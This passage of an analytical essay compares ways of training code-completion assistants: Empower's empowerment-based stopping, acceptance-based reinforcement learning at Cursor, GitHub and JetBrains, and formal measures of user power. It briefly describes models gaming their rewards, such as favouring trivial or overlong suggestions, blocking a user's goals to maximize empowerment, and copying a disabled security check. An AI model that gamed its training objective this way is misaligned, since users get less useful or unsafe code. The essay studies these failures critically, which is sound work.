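Empower again had the highest pass@1 with all three assistants, but with Qwen3-8B it led the capped, untrained model by only 2 points. Both scores have a standard error of 1.9 points, so that gap could easily be due to chance. The leads with the other two assistants, 11 and 7.5 points, are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The simulated programmer accepted suggestions from Base-10 more often than those from Empower with all three assistants. With the Llama assistant, it accepted 53.7% of suggestions from Base-10 and 31.7% from Empower, but solved only 15.6% of the problems with Base-10 and 28.2% with Empower. Ellis and colleagues propose that short suggestions are easier to accept but no more likely to lead to a correct program. A developer who chose between the two Llama assistants by acceptance rate would have picked the worse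 one. This doesn't show what training an assistant on acceptance would do, since Base-10 had no such training.

Empower also had the highest discounted pass rate in all six combinations. With Gemma and the Llama assistant, it scored 0.150, compared with 0.057 for the best alternatives. Its lead was smallest with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B, where it scored 0.176 against 0.162 for Base-10. These leads came from solving more problems, not from less work on each one. Dividing the discounted pass rate by pass@1 gives the average share of credit kept per solved problem. With Llama-3.3-70B and the Llama assistant, this share was 74% for Empower and 81% for Base-10, and it was also slightly higher for Base-10 in the other five combinations. This may be partly because the additional problems solved with Empower were harder and needed longer programs.

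### Why imitation at a fixed length did so badly

With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, fine-tuning at a fixed length often made the assistant worse. The Llama assistant's pass@1 fell from 17.0% before training to about 10% after training on 10-token or 20-token examples. Both Qwen assistants also did worse after fixed-length training than the untrained model with a 10-token cap.

A likely explanation is that the SFT assistants learned to guess. The training programs solve particular problems that the assistant never sees. An example that always runs for 20 tokens will often include a step that can't be predicted from the code above it, so the assistant learns to write such steps as readily as an import statement. The acceptance rates fit this explanation, because with Llama-3.3-70B the programmer accepted fewer than one in five suggestions from the SFT-20 assistants. Empower leaves most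 of those steps out of its examples, and the same programs then become useful for training, which is good evidence that it matters where an example ends.

It is harder to say whether the endpoint has to depend on the likelihood of the text. At η = 0.32, many of Empower's examples are probably much shorter than 10 tokens. SFT-RAND's examples average about 15, so it doesn't test whether shorter ones would have worked equally well. A better control would shuffle Empower's example lengths among the programs, so that the examples were just as short but no longer ended where the code becomes unpredictable. If an assistant trained on them did as well as Empower, their short length would explain the gain.

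The simulated programmer also has a narrower range of choices than a real one. Its goal is a program that passes the tests, and that goal never changes. It has to choose an algorithm, but it has no design preferences beyond those the tests capture. Ellis and colleagues note that real code often differs from contest solutions in style and difficulty, and that it may need a more robust scoring model.

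### The 192% figure

Ellis and colleagues state in their October 2025 abstract, and repeat on their project page, that Empower raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over an SFT baseline. Their results by combination give a smaller average increase, whichever baselines are chosen.

| Programmer | Assistant | Gain over SFT-20 | Gain over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
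| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 151% | 151% (SFT-20) |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 107% | 76% (SFT-10) |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 93% | 68% (SFT-10) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 191% | 66% (Base) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 31% | 10% (Base-10) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 72% | 43% (Base-10) |

Empower's average gain over SFT-20 is 117% with Gemma, 98% with Llama-3.3-70B and 107% over all six combinations. Only the largest of the six gains comes close to 192%. It came from Llama-3.3-70B with the Llama assistant, where pass@1 was 9.7% with SFT-20 and 28.2% with Empower. Allowing for rounding, this result could be the source of the 192% figure, although the abstract calls that figure an average. SFT-20 also did worse than the untrained model in this combination. Against the strongest alternative in each combination, Empower's average gain is 69%.

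The ICML abstract by Ellis and colleagues mentions neither the 192% figure nor the simulation. Its evidence is the 18-person study.

### The missing run without an assistant

Ellis and colleagues do not report how many problems the simulated programmer solves alone. The tables therefore show that Empower was better than the other assistants, but not that it was better than no assistant.

There is some reason to doubt that it was. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the same Gemma model, working alone, scores 29.7% on LiveCodeBench. Another table in the report lists 39.0%, so the score evidently depends a good deal on the test conditions. In the simulation, Gemma solved at most 17.8% of the problems with help from Empower, and between 6% and 10% with the other assistants.

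The figures are not directly comparable. The problems may differ, and Gemma normally writes a whole solution at once, whereas in the simulation it writes 10 tokens at a time, with an interruption after each piece and a limit on the total. These conditions could account for the entire drop, in which case the assistants may have helped Gemma recover some of the lost performance. It is equally possible that every assistant hindered Gemma, and that Empower did best because it hindered Gemma least.

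The discounted pass rate does not show whether Empower made the simulated programmer more capable. If Gemma could solve 29.7% of the problems alone within the simulation's limits, typing the full 500 tokens each time, its discounted pass rate would be 0.23, which is higher than the 0.156 it scored with the best assistant. A run under the same limits with an assistant that never suggests anything would show whether Empower had helped.

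## The case for training on what users accept and prefer

A company with a popular coding assistant can learn from real programmers instead of simulated ones. They react to its suggestions all day while working on their own projects, and their reactions reflect things that finished code doesn't record, such as whether a suggestion broke their concentration. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so a simulated user always introduces some error into training. This objection applies to Empower, because a language model wrote the programs used in its training and played the programmer in most of its tests.

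GitHub found that finished code can be poor training material. Its Copilot assistant offers next edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code near the cursor. GitHub first trained the model behind them on pull requests, the sets of changes that developers submit for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code, often suggested nothing, and performed worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests omit the order of the edits and the abandoned attempts, and they contain almost no cases where the code should have been left alone. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company, and a model fine-tuned on those outperformed the ordinary models. Empower's examples also come from finished programs. They show where the next token becomes hard to predict, but not when a programmer would have preferred no suggestion.

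### Training Cursor Tab on live reactions

Cursor's Tab model runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor. In September 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues wanted users to accept a larger share of its suggestions, but they point out that a more capable model would not be enough, because the code so far sometimes lacks the information needed to predict what the user will do. In those cases, the editor should show nothing.

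A developer can achieve this with a separate filter. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that Copilot computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. But a filter can only show or hide what the language model has already written. In the exam-score script, it would have to show or hide the whole block, including both the useful lines that read the file and the unwanted averaging function.

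Jackson and colleagues instead changed the model itself with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that works in a loop:

1. The current model serves users, with some randomness in what it suggests and whether it suggests anything.
2. The editor records each reaction and turns it into a reward.
3. Training makes outputs with high rewards more likely and outputs with negative rewards less likely.
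4. Cursor deploys the updated model and collects new reactions.

The third step relies on a theorem about the average reward J of a model with adjustable weights θ:

∇J = E[ R × ∇ log π(suggestion | code) ]

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a suggestion, R is the reward, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights for the fastest increase. Cursor can estimate the right-hand side by averaging over suggestions that users have reacted to. But the estimate is valid only for suggestions from the model being updated, so Cursor needs new reactions after each update. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a new version and collect the data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, it receives 25 to 33 million requests in that time, although not all produce a suggestion. By comparison, Ellis and colleagues trained Empower on about 3,300 examples in total.

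The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had at least 21% fewer unwanted ones to look past. That is a good result for a model that learned only from rewards. However, Jackson and colleagues do not report whether the two models differed in other ways, or whether programmers got more done.

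Outsiders can't easily check such results, because few of them have the data. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software. The code-completion methods it covers mostly took their rewards from comparisons with reference code, not from live users. Meanwhile, companies are collecting more user data. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on the interactions of individual Copilot users unless they opt out, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models starting April 2026*. It had already used data from Microsoft employees to raise acceptance rates in internal tests.

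### Deriving the acceptance threshold

Cursor's simplified rewards, and the 25% threshold that follows from them, are one case of a general rule. Let a be the reward for acceptance, b the penalty for rejection and p the chance that the user accepts. Showing the suggestion is worthwhile when

pa − (1 − p)b > 0, or equivalently p > b / (a + b)

Cursor's values are a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. Only their ratio matters, so rewards of 7.5 and −2.5 give the same threshold. Rewards of 0.2 and −0.8 raise the threshold to 80%. With no penalty, the model should always show something. The developer decides how certain the model must be before it interrupts, and the model learns from users which suggestions meet that standard.

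The model also chooses how much to write, and the same rewards can teach it to stop before a decision point. Suppose users would accept the lines that read the exam scores 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time if the averaging function came with them. The average reward is 0.65 without the function and 0.25 with it, so the model learns to leave the function out. An empowerment objective would make it stop at the same point, but would require estimating the user's influence.

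Unfortunately, these rewards also favour trivial suggestions. A closing bracket that users accept 95% of the time earns 0.70, more than the 0.65 for the lines that read the file. A developer could multiply the reward by the length of the suggestion, but this can lead the model to suggest the unwanted function again. If the file-reading lines have 40 tokens and the function adds another 80, the short suggestion earns 40 × 0.65 = 26 and the long one 120 × 0.25 = 30. Cursor's actual reward accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code. Whether Tab learns to stop at decision points depends on the formula, which Jackson and colleagues do not give.

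### GitHub's change of metric

GitHub originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. Shengyu Fu's *The road to better completions*, published by GitHub in October 2025, explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, which did not match what developers needed. A bracket and a working function count equally towards the acceptance rate, and the bracket is easier to get right. Short suggestions were also accepted more often in the Empower simulations with Llama-3.3-70B, although they led to fewer correct programs.

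GitHub therefore began to optimize for accepted-and-retained characters as well. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) defines this as the number of characters per user that the user accepts and has not reverted after 30 seconds or 5 minutes. If the programmer keeps the lines of the exam-score script that read the file but deletes the averaging function within that time, only the lines that read the file count.

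GitHub reported that users accepted and kept 20% more characters with its new completion model, and that the acceptance rate was 12% higher. The model also produced tokens three times as fast and cut the delay before a suggestion by 35%. Faster suggestions are easier to use, so the change in training goal may explain only part of the improvement.

The new metric is also biased, because longer suggestions raise the character count even if users keep the same fraction of each one. An early version of GitHub's model, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote completions that were too long and full of comments, and GitHub had to add a penalty for unnecessary commentary. The Microsoft teams now compare each new model with the current one on a dozen measures, including dismissed suggestions, because an improvement in one can hide a decline in another.

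### Rewards from a judge

Users can react only to suggestions they have seen, so GitHub and Microsoft use a large language model in place of human annotators to score new ones during preference training. The model applies written criteria based on what developers have liked and disliked.

The Microsoft teams adjusted their judge to match users' real reactions. They collected cases in which users had accepted an edit suggestion, rejected one, or received none from the earlier model. The judge scored these cases, and an AI agent reviewed its mistakes and rewrote its instructions. After 24 rounds, the judge wrongly failed 8.4% fewer good cases and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer bad ones. The teams measured this on the same cases they used for the adjustment, so the judge may do less well on new ones.

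In training, every response earns 1 or 0. If the recorded example calls for no edit, the model earns 1 only by proposing nothing. If the example contains an edit, proposing nothing can still earn 1. A judge scores responses from 0 to 1, and a response with no edit needs 0.5 to pass, while an edit needs 0.8. The teams found that models did better with real users when the judge was lenient towards proposing nothing in unclear cases.

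GitHub had earlier used similar methods to make its next-edit model less quick to suggest changes. It added training examples where the right response was no edit, removed ambiguous examples and trained the model against a judge. The table compares each 2025 release with the model it replaced, in tests on users.

| Measure | April | May | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | +17.9% | −18.8% | −24.5% |
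| Acceptance rate | +10.0% | +23.2% | +26.5% |
| Rate of hiding suggestions | −17.5% | −20.0% | −25.6% |

The May and November results resemble Cursor's. The first two rows together imply that the number of accepted suggestions did not change in May and fell by about 4% in November. A developer can therefore train a model to make fewer suggestions without using live reactions as the reward. GitHub still needed users' complaints to learn that the model was making too many suggestions, and live tests to confirm that the changes had helped.

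In *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*, the same group of developers (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) used what people did next to train a model that predicts where in a file the user will make the next change, even far from the cursor. The first version suggested too many jumps because its training data contained few cases where the cursor should stay put. After the developers added more such cases, users wrote 23% more code through next edit suggestions than with the standard version, but they rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. The developers then rewarded the model for predicting a place close to where the user's cursor went, and penalized unnecessary jumps. Rejections fell and the amount of code written through suggestions rose again. Like Empower, this method learns from what people do without asking for their approval, but its data also includes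 cases where they stayed put.

### Predicting whether a user will accept

JetBrains, which makes programming editors, added smaller models around its language model without changing the language model itself. Only 31% of the language model's completions reached the screen, and users accepted 31% of those, so about nine in ten went unused. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes two classifiers that reduce this waste. The trigger model uses 120 features, such as typing speed, to decide whether to request a completion. The filter model then decides whether to show the completion, using several hundred more features that describe the completion and the surrounding context.

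Both classifiers learned from usage logs, with accepted completions as positive examples and ignored or dismissed ones as negative examples. They consist of many small decision trees, which run quickly enough to keep up with typing. De Moor and colleagues also tried a larger neural network that could read the code itself. At some settings it blocked more completions while losing the same amount of accepted text, but it raised the acceptance rate less. It was also slower and might memorize private code.

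The table gives the changes in live tests against a control group. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

| Classifier and language | Acceptance rate | Cancel rate | Share of code completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6%* |
| Filter, Python | +32.9% | −15.5%* | −14.0%* |
| Filter, Kotlin | +47.6% | −35.0%* | −13.9%* |
| Trigger, Kotlin | +2.7% | −4.5% | −2.4% |

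The cancel rate counts only explicit dismissals, such as pressing Escape. The last column shows JetBrains' main measure of quality, the proportion of all written characters that came from completions, which fell in all four tests. The three filter tests had only 62 to 151 users per group, so their declines are inconclusive. The trigger test had about 1,750 users per group, and its decline was small but statistically significant. The filters evidently removed many unwanted suggestions, and probably some that users would have accepted. The acceptance rate can therefore rise while completions help less overall, so Cursor's apparently steady number of accepted suggestions is more impressive than its acceptance rate alone.

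Users also changed how they worked in response to the trigger model, which created more occasions for a completion. As a result, although the model blocked about 20% of the requests that reached it, the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. Training on old logs cannot account for this change. De Moor and colleagues see Cursor's live training as a promising alternative that might make a separate trigger unnecessary.

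### Timing and presentation

The same suggestion can be welcome after a pause and annoying in the middle of a word. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes an assistant that adjusts how long it waits before making a suggestion. Once a minute, a language model classifies the programmer as writing new code, which sets the permitted delay at 0.8 to 1.4 seconds, or debugging, which sets it at 1.0 to 1.6 seconds. Within that range, the delay shortens if the programmer accepted many suggestions in the last minute and lengthens if they accepted few. It can change by at most 0.1 seconds per minute, so that users don't notice sudden jumps.

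Nine developers used the assistant regularly during a two-month deployment with three phases.

| Phase | Suggestions | Acceptance rate | Rejected within 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5,460 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Fixed delay | 1,225 | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| Adaptive delay | 1,032 | 18.6% | 0.3% |

The last column gives the share of all suggestions that users dismissed too quickly to have read. Most of the improvement came from introducing a delay. The further gain from adapting the delay is much less certain. The phases ran one after another without a control group, so that gain may have come from developers getting used to the tool or moving on to different work. The reported p-value of 0.045 also assumes that the suggestions are independent, although they all went to the same few developers.

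Copilot sometimes showed an ignored suggestion again in another form. In a randomized test, the Microsoft teams changed the editor to prevent this and kept the model the same. Dismissals fell by 22%, while the number of accepted suggestions did not change significantly. Reactions therefore depend on timing and presentation as well as on the code. An assistant trained on reactions can learn when an interruption is unwelcome, which is useful if the aim is to interrupt people less. But it may also lose reward for a good suggestion that the editor displayed badly.

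### Comparing the two stopping rules

Empower ends a training example when the text becomes too unlikely, while acceptance training teaches the model to hold back when the user is too unlikely to accept. If users accepted only text that exactly matched what they were about to type, the chance of acceptance would equal the probability of the text. The two rules would then be nearly the same, because both would set a minimum for that probability. Cursor's 25% minimum, equivalent to 2 bits, would fall between Empower's two settings, which correspond to about 80% (η = 0.32) and 6% (η = 4). The η = 4 setting, used in Empower's user study, would therefore allow more guessing than Cursor's simplified rule.

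Real users also accept some text they would not have typed and dismiss some that they would have typed. The table applies both rules to the exam-score script, using invented probabilities.

| Possible suggestion | Probability of the text | Chance of acceptance | Empower at η = 0.32 | Acceptance rule at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines that open the score file | 90% | 90% | Write | Show |
| One of ten equally likely analyses | 10% | 10% | Stop | Show nothing |
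| An average, with a ranking equally likely | 50% | 50% | Stop | Show |
| A comment with ten equally good wordings | 10% | 90% | Stop | Show |
| A bracket that the user is already typing | 99% | 10% | Write | Show nothing |

The rules give the same result for routine code and for open-ended choices. They give different results for the average only because their cut-offs differ, and a developer could remove that difference by raising the acceptance threshold above 50%.

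No choice of cut-offs would give the right result for the last two rows. The comment could be worded in many ways, so each wording is improbable, but the user would be happy with any of them. A method based on likelihood would leave the wording to the user, even though acceptance data would show that the user doesn't mind. The bracket is almost certain, but reading a suggestion takes longer than typing one character, and Empower's training data contains nothing about how disruptive an interruption is. Acceptance training handles both cases better, which is the strongest argument for it.

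An acceptance rule also depends on who the user is. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company and predicted acceptance with 92% accuracy on a sample balanced between accepted and rejected ones. The most important predictors were the editor version, which they used as a stand-in for the version of the underlying model, and the share of earlier suggestions the developer had accepted. Personalization is useful because people want different things. Some developers told GitHub that its next edit suggestions were too eager, while others wanted them to appear immediately and continuously. But a filter that relies heavily on past behaviour may hide a correct suggestion from someone who seldom accepts any, leaving no record that the person would have accepted it.

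Empower avoids that problem because its threshold doesn't depend on past reactions. It also doesn't depend on the user noticing a mistake. If the programmer would accept the averaging function 90% of the time because it looks plausible, but would have written it only half the time, an acceptance rule shows it, while Empower at η = 0.32 leaves it out. Counting retained characters helps if the programmer deletes the function within five minutes, but if they find the mistake the next day, the function has already counted as a success.

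## Whether the empowerment estimate finds the decisions that matter

Empower treats text that is hard to predict as the user's decision. This works in the exam-score script because the choice between an average and a ranking is both hard to predict and important. However, the scoring model measures only predictability. Programmers make many unpredictable choices that hardly matter, and some of their very important choices are easy to predict.

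### Predictability and importance

The inference is sound in one direction. Low entropy implies little influence, because a programmer's influence over the code through a piece of text cannot exceed the text's entropy. The same limit applies to influence over what the program does, since that depends on the code. If 99% of programmers would open the score file with the same line and 1% with one other line, the entropy is 0.08 bits. If that 1% were instead split evenly among 1,000 other lines, the entropy would still be only 0.18 bits. An assistant that writes the usual line therefore takes very little influence away from the user.

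The reverse does not follow, as the table shows with invented probabilities. In this example, nobody changes the text afterwards, so the influence over the code equals the entropy.

| Part of the exam-score script | Likely versions | Influence over the code | Influence over the printed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line that opens the file | One at 99%, another at 1% | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |
| Name for the list of scores | Eight at 12.5% each | 3 bits | 0 bits |
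| Analysis | Average or ranking, 50% each | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Security check for uploads | Off at 97%, on at 3% | 0.19 bits | 0 bits |

The name of the list carries three times as many bits as the analysis, but the script prints the same results whatever the name is. At η = 0.32, Empower ends a training example before either one. Stopping at the name does little harm, since the programmer types one word and the assistant can continue, but it makes the assistant less useful because most programmers would have been happy with any of the eight names.

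At η = 4, the name can determine whether the assistant learns to choose the analysis. If the script already has a name for the list, the analysis adds only 1 bit and fits within the limit. If the programmer still has to name the list, the name uses 3 bits and the analysis would bring the total to the limit of 4, so the example ends before the analysis.

Disabling a security check can be a predictable choice with serious consequences. Code that sends data over the internet normally checks that the receiving server is genuine. Suppose the older scripts in a school's project turn this check off because of a past problem with a test server, and 97% of programmers copy the line. Turning the check off then adds only 0.04 bits to Empower's running total, so the assistant learns to do it. Anyone who can impersonate the server could now collect the students' scores. Entropy depends only on the probabilities,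 so it would be just as low if the other 3% were choosing a different colour for a chart.

What users lose when an assistant chooses for them depends on how often they would have chosen differently, how often they fail to notice, and how much damage the wrong choice does. Low entropy limits only the first of these. Suppose 3% of users would have turned the security check on, nobody notices that it is missing, and its absence causes those users an average of 10 hours of trouble. The average loss across all users is then 18 minutes. If the assistant picks the wrong name seven times out of eight and each correction takes five seconds, the average loss is about four seconds, even though the choice of name has about 15 times as much entropy.

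The 2005 definition of empowerment would not identify the security check either. A programmer can turn the check on or off, so the capacity is 1 bit, but the same is true of any line the programmer could write in two ways.

### Stopping in the middle of boilerplate

A long run of predictable tokens can use up Empower's limit before the text reaches a decision. Suppose a script has 60 tokens of boilerplate, each 99% likely, followed by the choice between an average and a ranking. Each boilerplate token adds 0.0145 bits. At η = 0.32, an example that starts at the beginning of the boilerplate ends after 22 tokens, probably in the middle of a line.

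Training examples start at random points, so some begin close enough to the choice to reach it. Of the 60 possible starting points in the boilerplate, 22 give an example that ends at the choice and 38 give one that ends earlier. At η = 4, every example gets through the boilerplate but also includes the choice of analysis. A threshold of 0.9 bits would work from every starting point here, but no threshold would do so if the boilerplate were longer than about 70 tokens.

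An alternative is to end the example at the first token that is hard to predict on its own. This rule would find the choice of analysis after any amount of boilerplate, but the risk of including a wrong token would grow with the length of the example. Even if each token has a probability of 99%, there is only a 55% chance that 60 of them in a row are all what the programmer would type. The running total limits this risk. A developer could use both rules and end the example at whichever limit comes first.

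### The model's uncertainty and the user's

The scoring model may also be uncertain when the user is not. A school might have its own function for loading marks, whose name isn't in the model's training data. If the model assigns equal probability to 64 names, the correct one adds 6 bits, even though the programmer has nothing to decide because only one name works. It is still reasonable for the assistant to stop there, because it would probably get the name wrong.

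Much the same is true of the analysis, because a teacher who sat down to write a ranking had already made that decision before typing anything. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if people with the same goal always act the same way in the same situation, all the information in their actions is information about their goal. The bit of information that Empower finds at the analysis may therefore measure what the assistant doesn't know about the teacher, even if the teacher is no longer deciding anything. That uncertainty is a good reason for the assistant to stop, but it isn't the reason that supporters of empowerment usually give.

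The opposite error is more harmful. Suppose 95% of the programs in the training data continue with an average, but a particular user wants a ranking half the time. This user's choice carries a full bit of information, but the average adds only 0.07 bits to the running total, so the assistant will usually learn to write the average.

The derivation of Empower's rule protects against this only when the mean is taken over the programmer's own code. There, a scoring model that misjudges the programmer overestimates the entropy on average. In this user's programs, choosing the average would add 0.07 bits and choosing the ranking 4.32, for a mean of 2.2 bits, which is above the true value of 1. In the other people's programs, the mean is 0.29 bits, which is below it. A company that trains one assistant on everyone's code therefore loses this protection for users with unusual habits.

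Ellis and colleagues measured how well people and simulated programmers worked with the assistant, but not how often its training examples end at real decisions. Testing this directly would be fairly easy. Programmers could mark the choices that mattered in their own recent code, and researchers could count how many of the places where Empower would stop are at marked choices, and how many marked choices it would have continued past.

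### Nine bits of empowerment with every goal out of reach

Even a perfect estimate of the user's influence would include influence that the user does not want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an example to prove that empowerment can rise while every goal becomes unreachable. A person starts in a hall with four rooms leading off it and wants to enter one particular room. There is also a board of seven on-off switches, which have nothing to do with any of the goals. The person has three steps, and at each step can try to enter a room, flip one switch or wait. An assistant that doesn't know the goal can either block the rooms and let the switches work, or open the rooms and freeze the switches.

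With the toggles working, each step has eight possible results, because either one of the seven toggles flips or nothing happens. Three steps give 8³ = 512 possible histories, so the person's empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. With the rooms open, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps and must then stay there. This gives 12 histories, plus one in which the person never enters a room. Empowerment is then log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits, so an assistant that maximized empowerment would block all four rooms.

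The same happens whenever there are more toggles than goals, and the gap grows without limit as the number of toggles or steps increases. In this example, two toggles would be enough, because they allow 3³ = 27 histories. The result also holds under the 2005 definition, which counts only final states instead of whole histories. Three steps can leave the seven toggles in 64 arrangements, which gives 6 bits. With the rooms open, the person ends up in one of the rooms or in the hall, which gives 2.32 bits.

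Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply this result to earlier empowerment assistants, including AvE and ESR. The result fits AvE well, because random rollouts would flip the toggles and reach many different end states. ESR uses effective empowerment, so the outcome depends on what the person does. The table assumes that the person heads straight for the intended room and keeps trying if it is blocked.

| Measure | Toggles work, rooms blocked | Rooms open, toggles frozen |
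|---|---|---|
| Goals within reach | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Effective empowerment | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Effective empowerment is higher with the right assistant here, because a person who keeps trying a blocked room affects nothing. But someone who gave up on the rooms and flipped toggles at random would have up to 9 bits of effective empowerment. An assistant trained with that person could learn to keep the rooms blocked.

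### Swapping the goals

An interface can also respond to a person's goal but deliver the wrong result every time. To study this, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goal revelation as the number of bits an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. In one of their examples, a person has one of two equally likely goals, and the interface delivers the intended one 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it fails in the same way for both goals. An observer learns the goal exactly, which is one bit, when the interface succeeds and learns nothing when it fails, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

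If the two results are swapped, a programmer who asks for an average gets a ranking, and one who asks for a ranking gets an average. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out the goal in nine cases out of ten, and goal revelation remains 0.9 bits. But goal attainment, the probability that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it, falls from 90% to zero for both goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of equally likely goals and any reshuffling of results among them. Mutual information depends on how different the results are from one another, and reshuffling doesn't change those differences. An assistant that maximized such a measure would therefore have no reason to prefer the working interface. Reddy, Levine and Dragan had noticed a simple case in 2022. Randomly reassigning an interface's keys does not change how much information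 a user's commands carry about the next state. They added a second term to their objective, on the assumption that people give more erratic commands when an interface is confusing.

Both examples are contrived, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments. Each had 50 situations in which a person chose among eight actions that could lead to five outcomes. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the best situation in 57.8% of the environments. Even when they disagreed, the situation with the highest goal revelation usually had high empowerment too, since on average it was at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Irrelevant toggles could make the two measures disagree far more often, but these environments had none. They also had no swapped results, which would change neither measure but could stop people from reaching their goals.

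### Scoring the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham propose measuring people's power by how many goals they could reach and how reliably. For each possible goal g, they first calculate the person's capability C in the current state s:

- C(s, g) = 1 if the state already meets the goal.
- C(s, g) = γ × (the average of C over the possible next states) if it does not and the interaction continues.
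- C(s, g) = 0 if the interaction has ended without meeting the goal.

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so C is the person's goal attainment, reduced a little for each step of delay. The person's power is then

Power(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ gives extra weight to reliable goals. With ζ = 2, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals that each have a 50% chance give 4 × 0.25 = 1, or 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham derive the form of this sum from a list of requirements, such as treating all goals alike and ignoring unreachable ones. The formula for C is partly a practical choice, since their requirements allow others and they picked the simplest.

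If the four rooms are the only goals and there is no discount, the person in the hall has 2 bits of power when the rooms are open. When the rooms are blocked, the sum is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Swapping the results of an interface also reduces the sum to zero, so this measure gives the right answer in both examples.

Computing the score requires a list of possible goals, a model of what each action leads to, and a model of how the user would pursue each goal, but the assistant doesn't need to know or guess the user's actual goal. Heitzig and Potham's paper is theoretical and leaves large-scale estimation to later work. For a coding assistant, one could estimate the score by giving a simulated programmer each goal in turn and counting how often it succeeds. Comparing two places to stop, with 10 goals and 20 attempts per goal from each place, would take 400 programming sessions.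 Empower needs only the probabilities that a language model produces in a single pass over the text.

The list of goals can also determine the result. Suppose any analysis of the exam scores takes 20 steps to write, γ is 0.99 per step and ζ is 2. If the assistant has already written the average, that goal is complete, but every other analysis takes 30 steps because the programmer has to delete the average first. The table compares the programmer's power in the two cases.

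| Analyses on the list | Assistant stops | Assistant writes the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 bits | 0.63 bits |
| 10 | 2.74 bits | 2.57 bits |

The assistant should write the average if the list has three or fewer analyses, and stop if it has four or more. A developer could therefore change the assistant's behaviour by listing several kinds of ranking as separate goals, without learning anything new about users.

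Heitzig and Potham recognize that some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest making every possible state a goal, which would remove the need for a list. In programming, however, two scripts that differ only in a variable's name would then count as two goals, so the estimate would again count trivial choices. They also suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it. This would help with both problems, but the assistant would again have to estimate what users want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system trained to maximize the score could exploit the choice of goals.

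The score can take human mistakes into account. Suppose a person orders an assistant to do one of two things and gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time. With γ = 0.99, asking for confirmation once raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay. Heitzig and Potham point out that an assistant that maximized the original form of empowerment would have no reason to ask. A coding assistant could use such a calculation to decide whether to ask for confirmation before deleting a file of scores.

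The score also limits the number of options, because people make more mistakes with a longer menu, whereas empowerment always favours more options. But this limit may be too high. If someone is 20 times as likely to pick the intended option as any other particular option, then with ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham recommend, the score is highest for a menu of 19 or 20 options. The person would pick the intended option from that menu only slightly more than half the time. With ζ = 5, the score is highest at about five options, and the person would pick correctly about 83% of the time.

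A score for one user also leaves out everyone else. Yang and colleagues found that empowering one person can reduce a bystander's empowerment, and they give the example of a coding assistant whose infrastructure changes break other developers' workflows. Heitzig and Potham's full objective combines the power of everyone affected and gives the most weight to the people with the least power.

### Restricting what counts as influence

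Supporters of empowerment can deal with irrelevant choices more simply by leaving them out of the calculation. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this for agents that maximize their own empowerment. They warn that such an agent can otherwise score highly by disturbing insignificant things it controls.

One of their environments is a closed arena with a ball and a simulated four-legged robot. The state consists of 42 numbers, including the robot's joint angles and the positions of the robot and the ball. When all 42 counted towards empowerment, the robot could be empowered without touching the ball, and it learned to walk to the middle of the arena, where it had room to move in every direction. When only the ball's position counted, it learned to go to the ball and kick it in different directions. The robot could observe the full state in both cases, so the restriction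 changed only what it was trying to influence.

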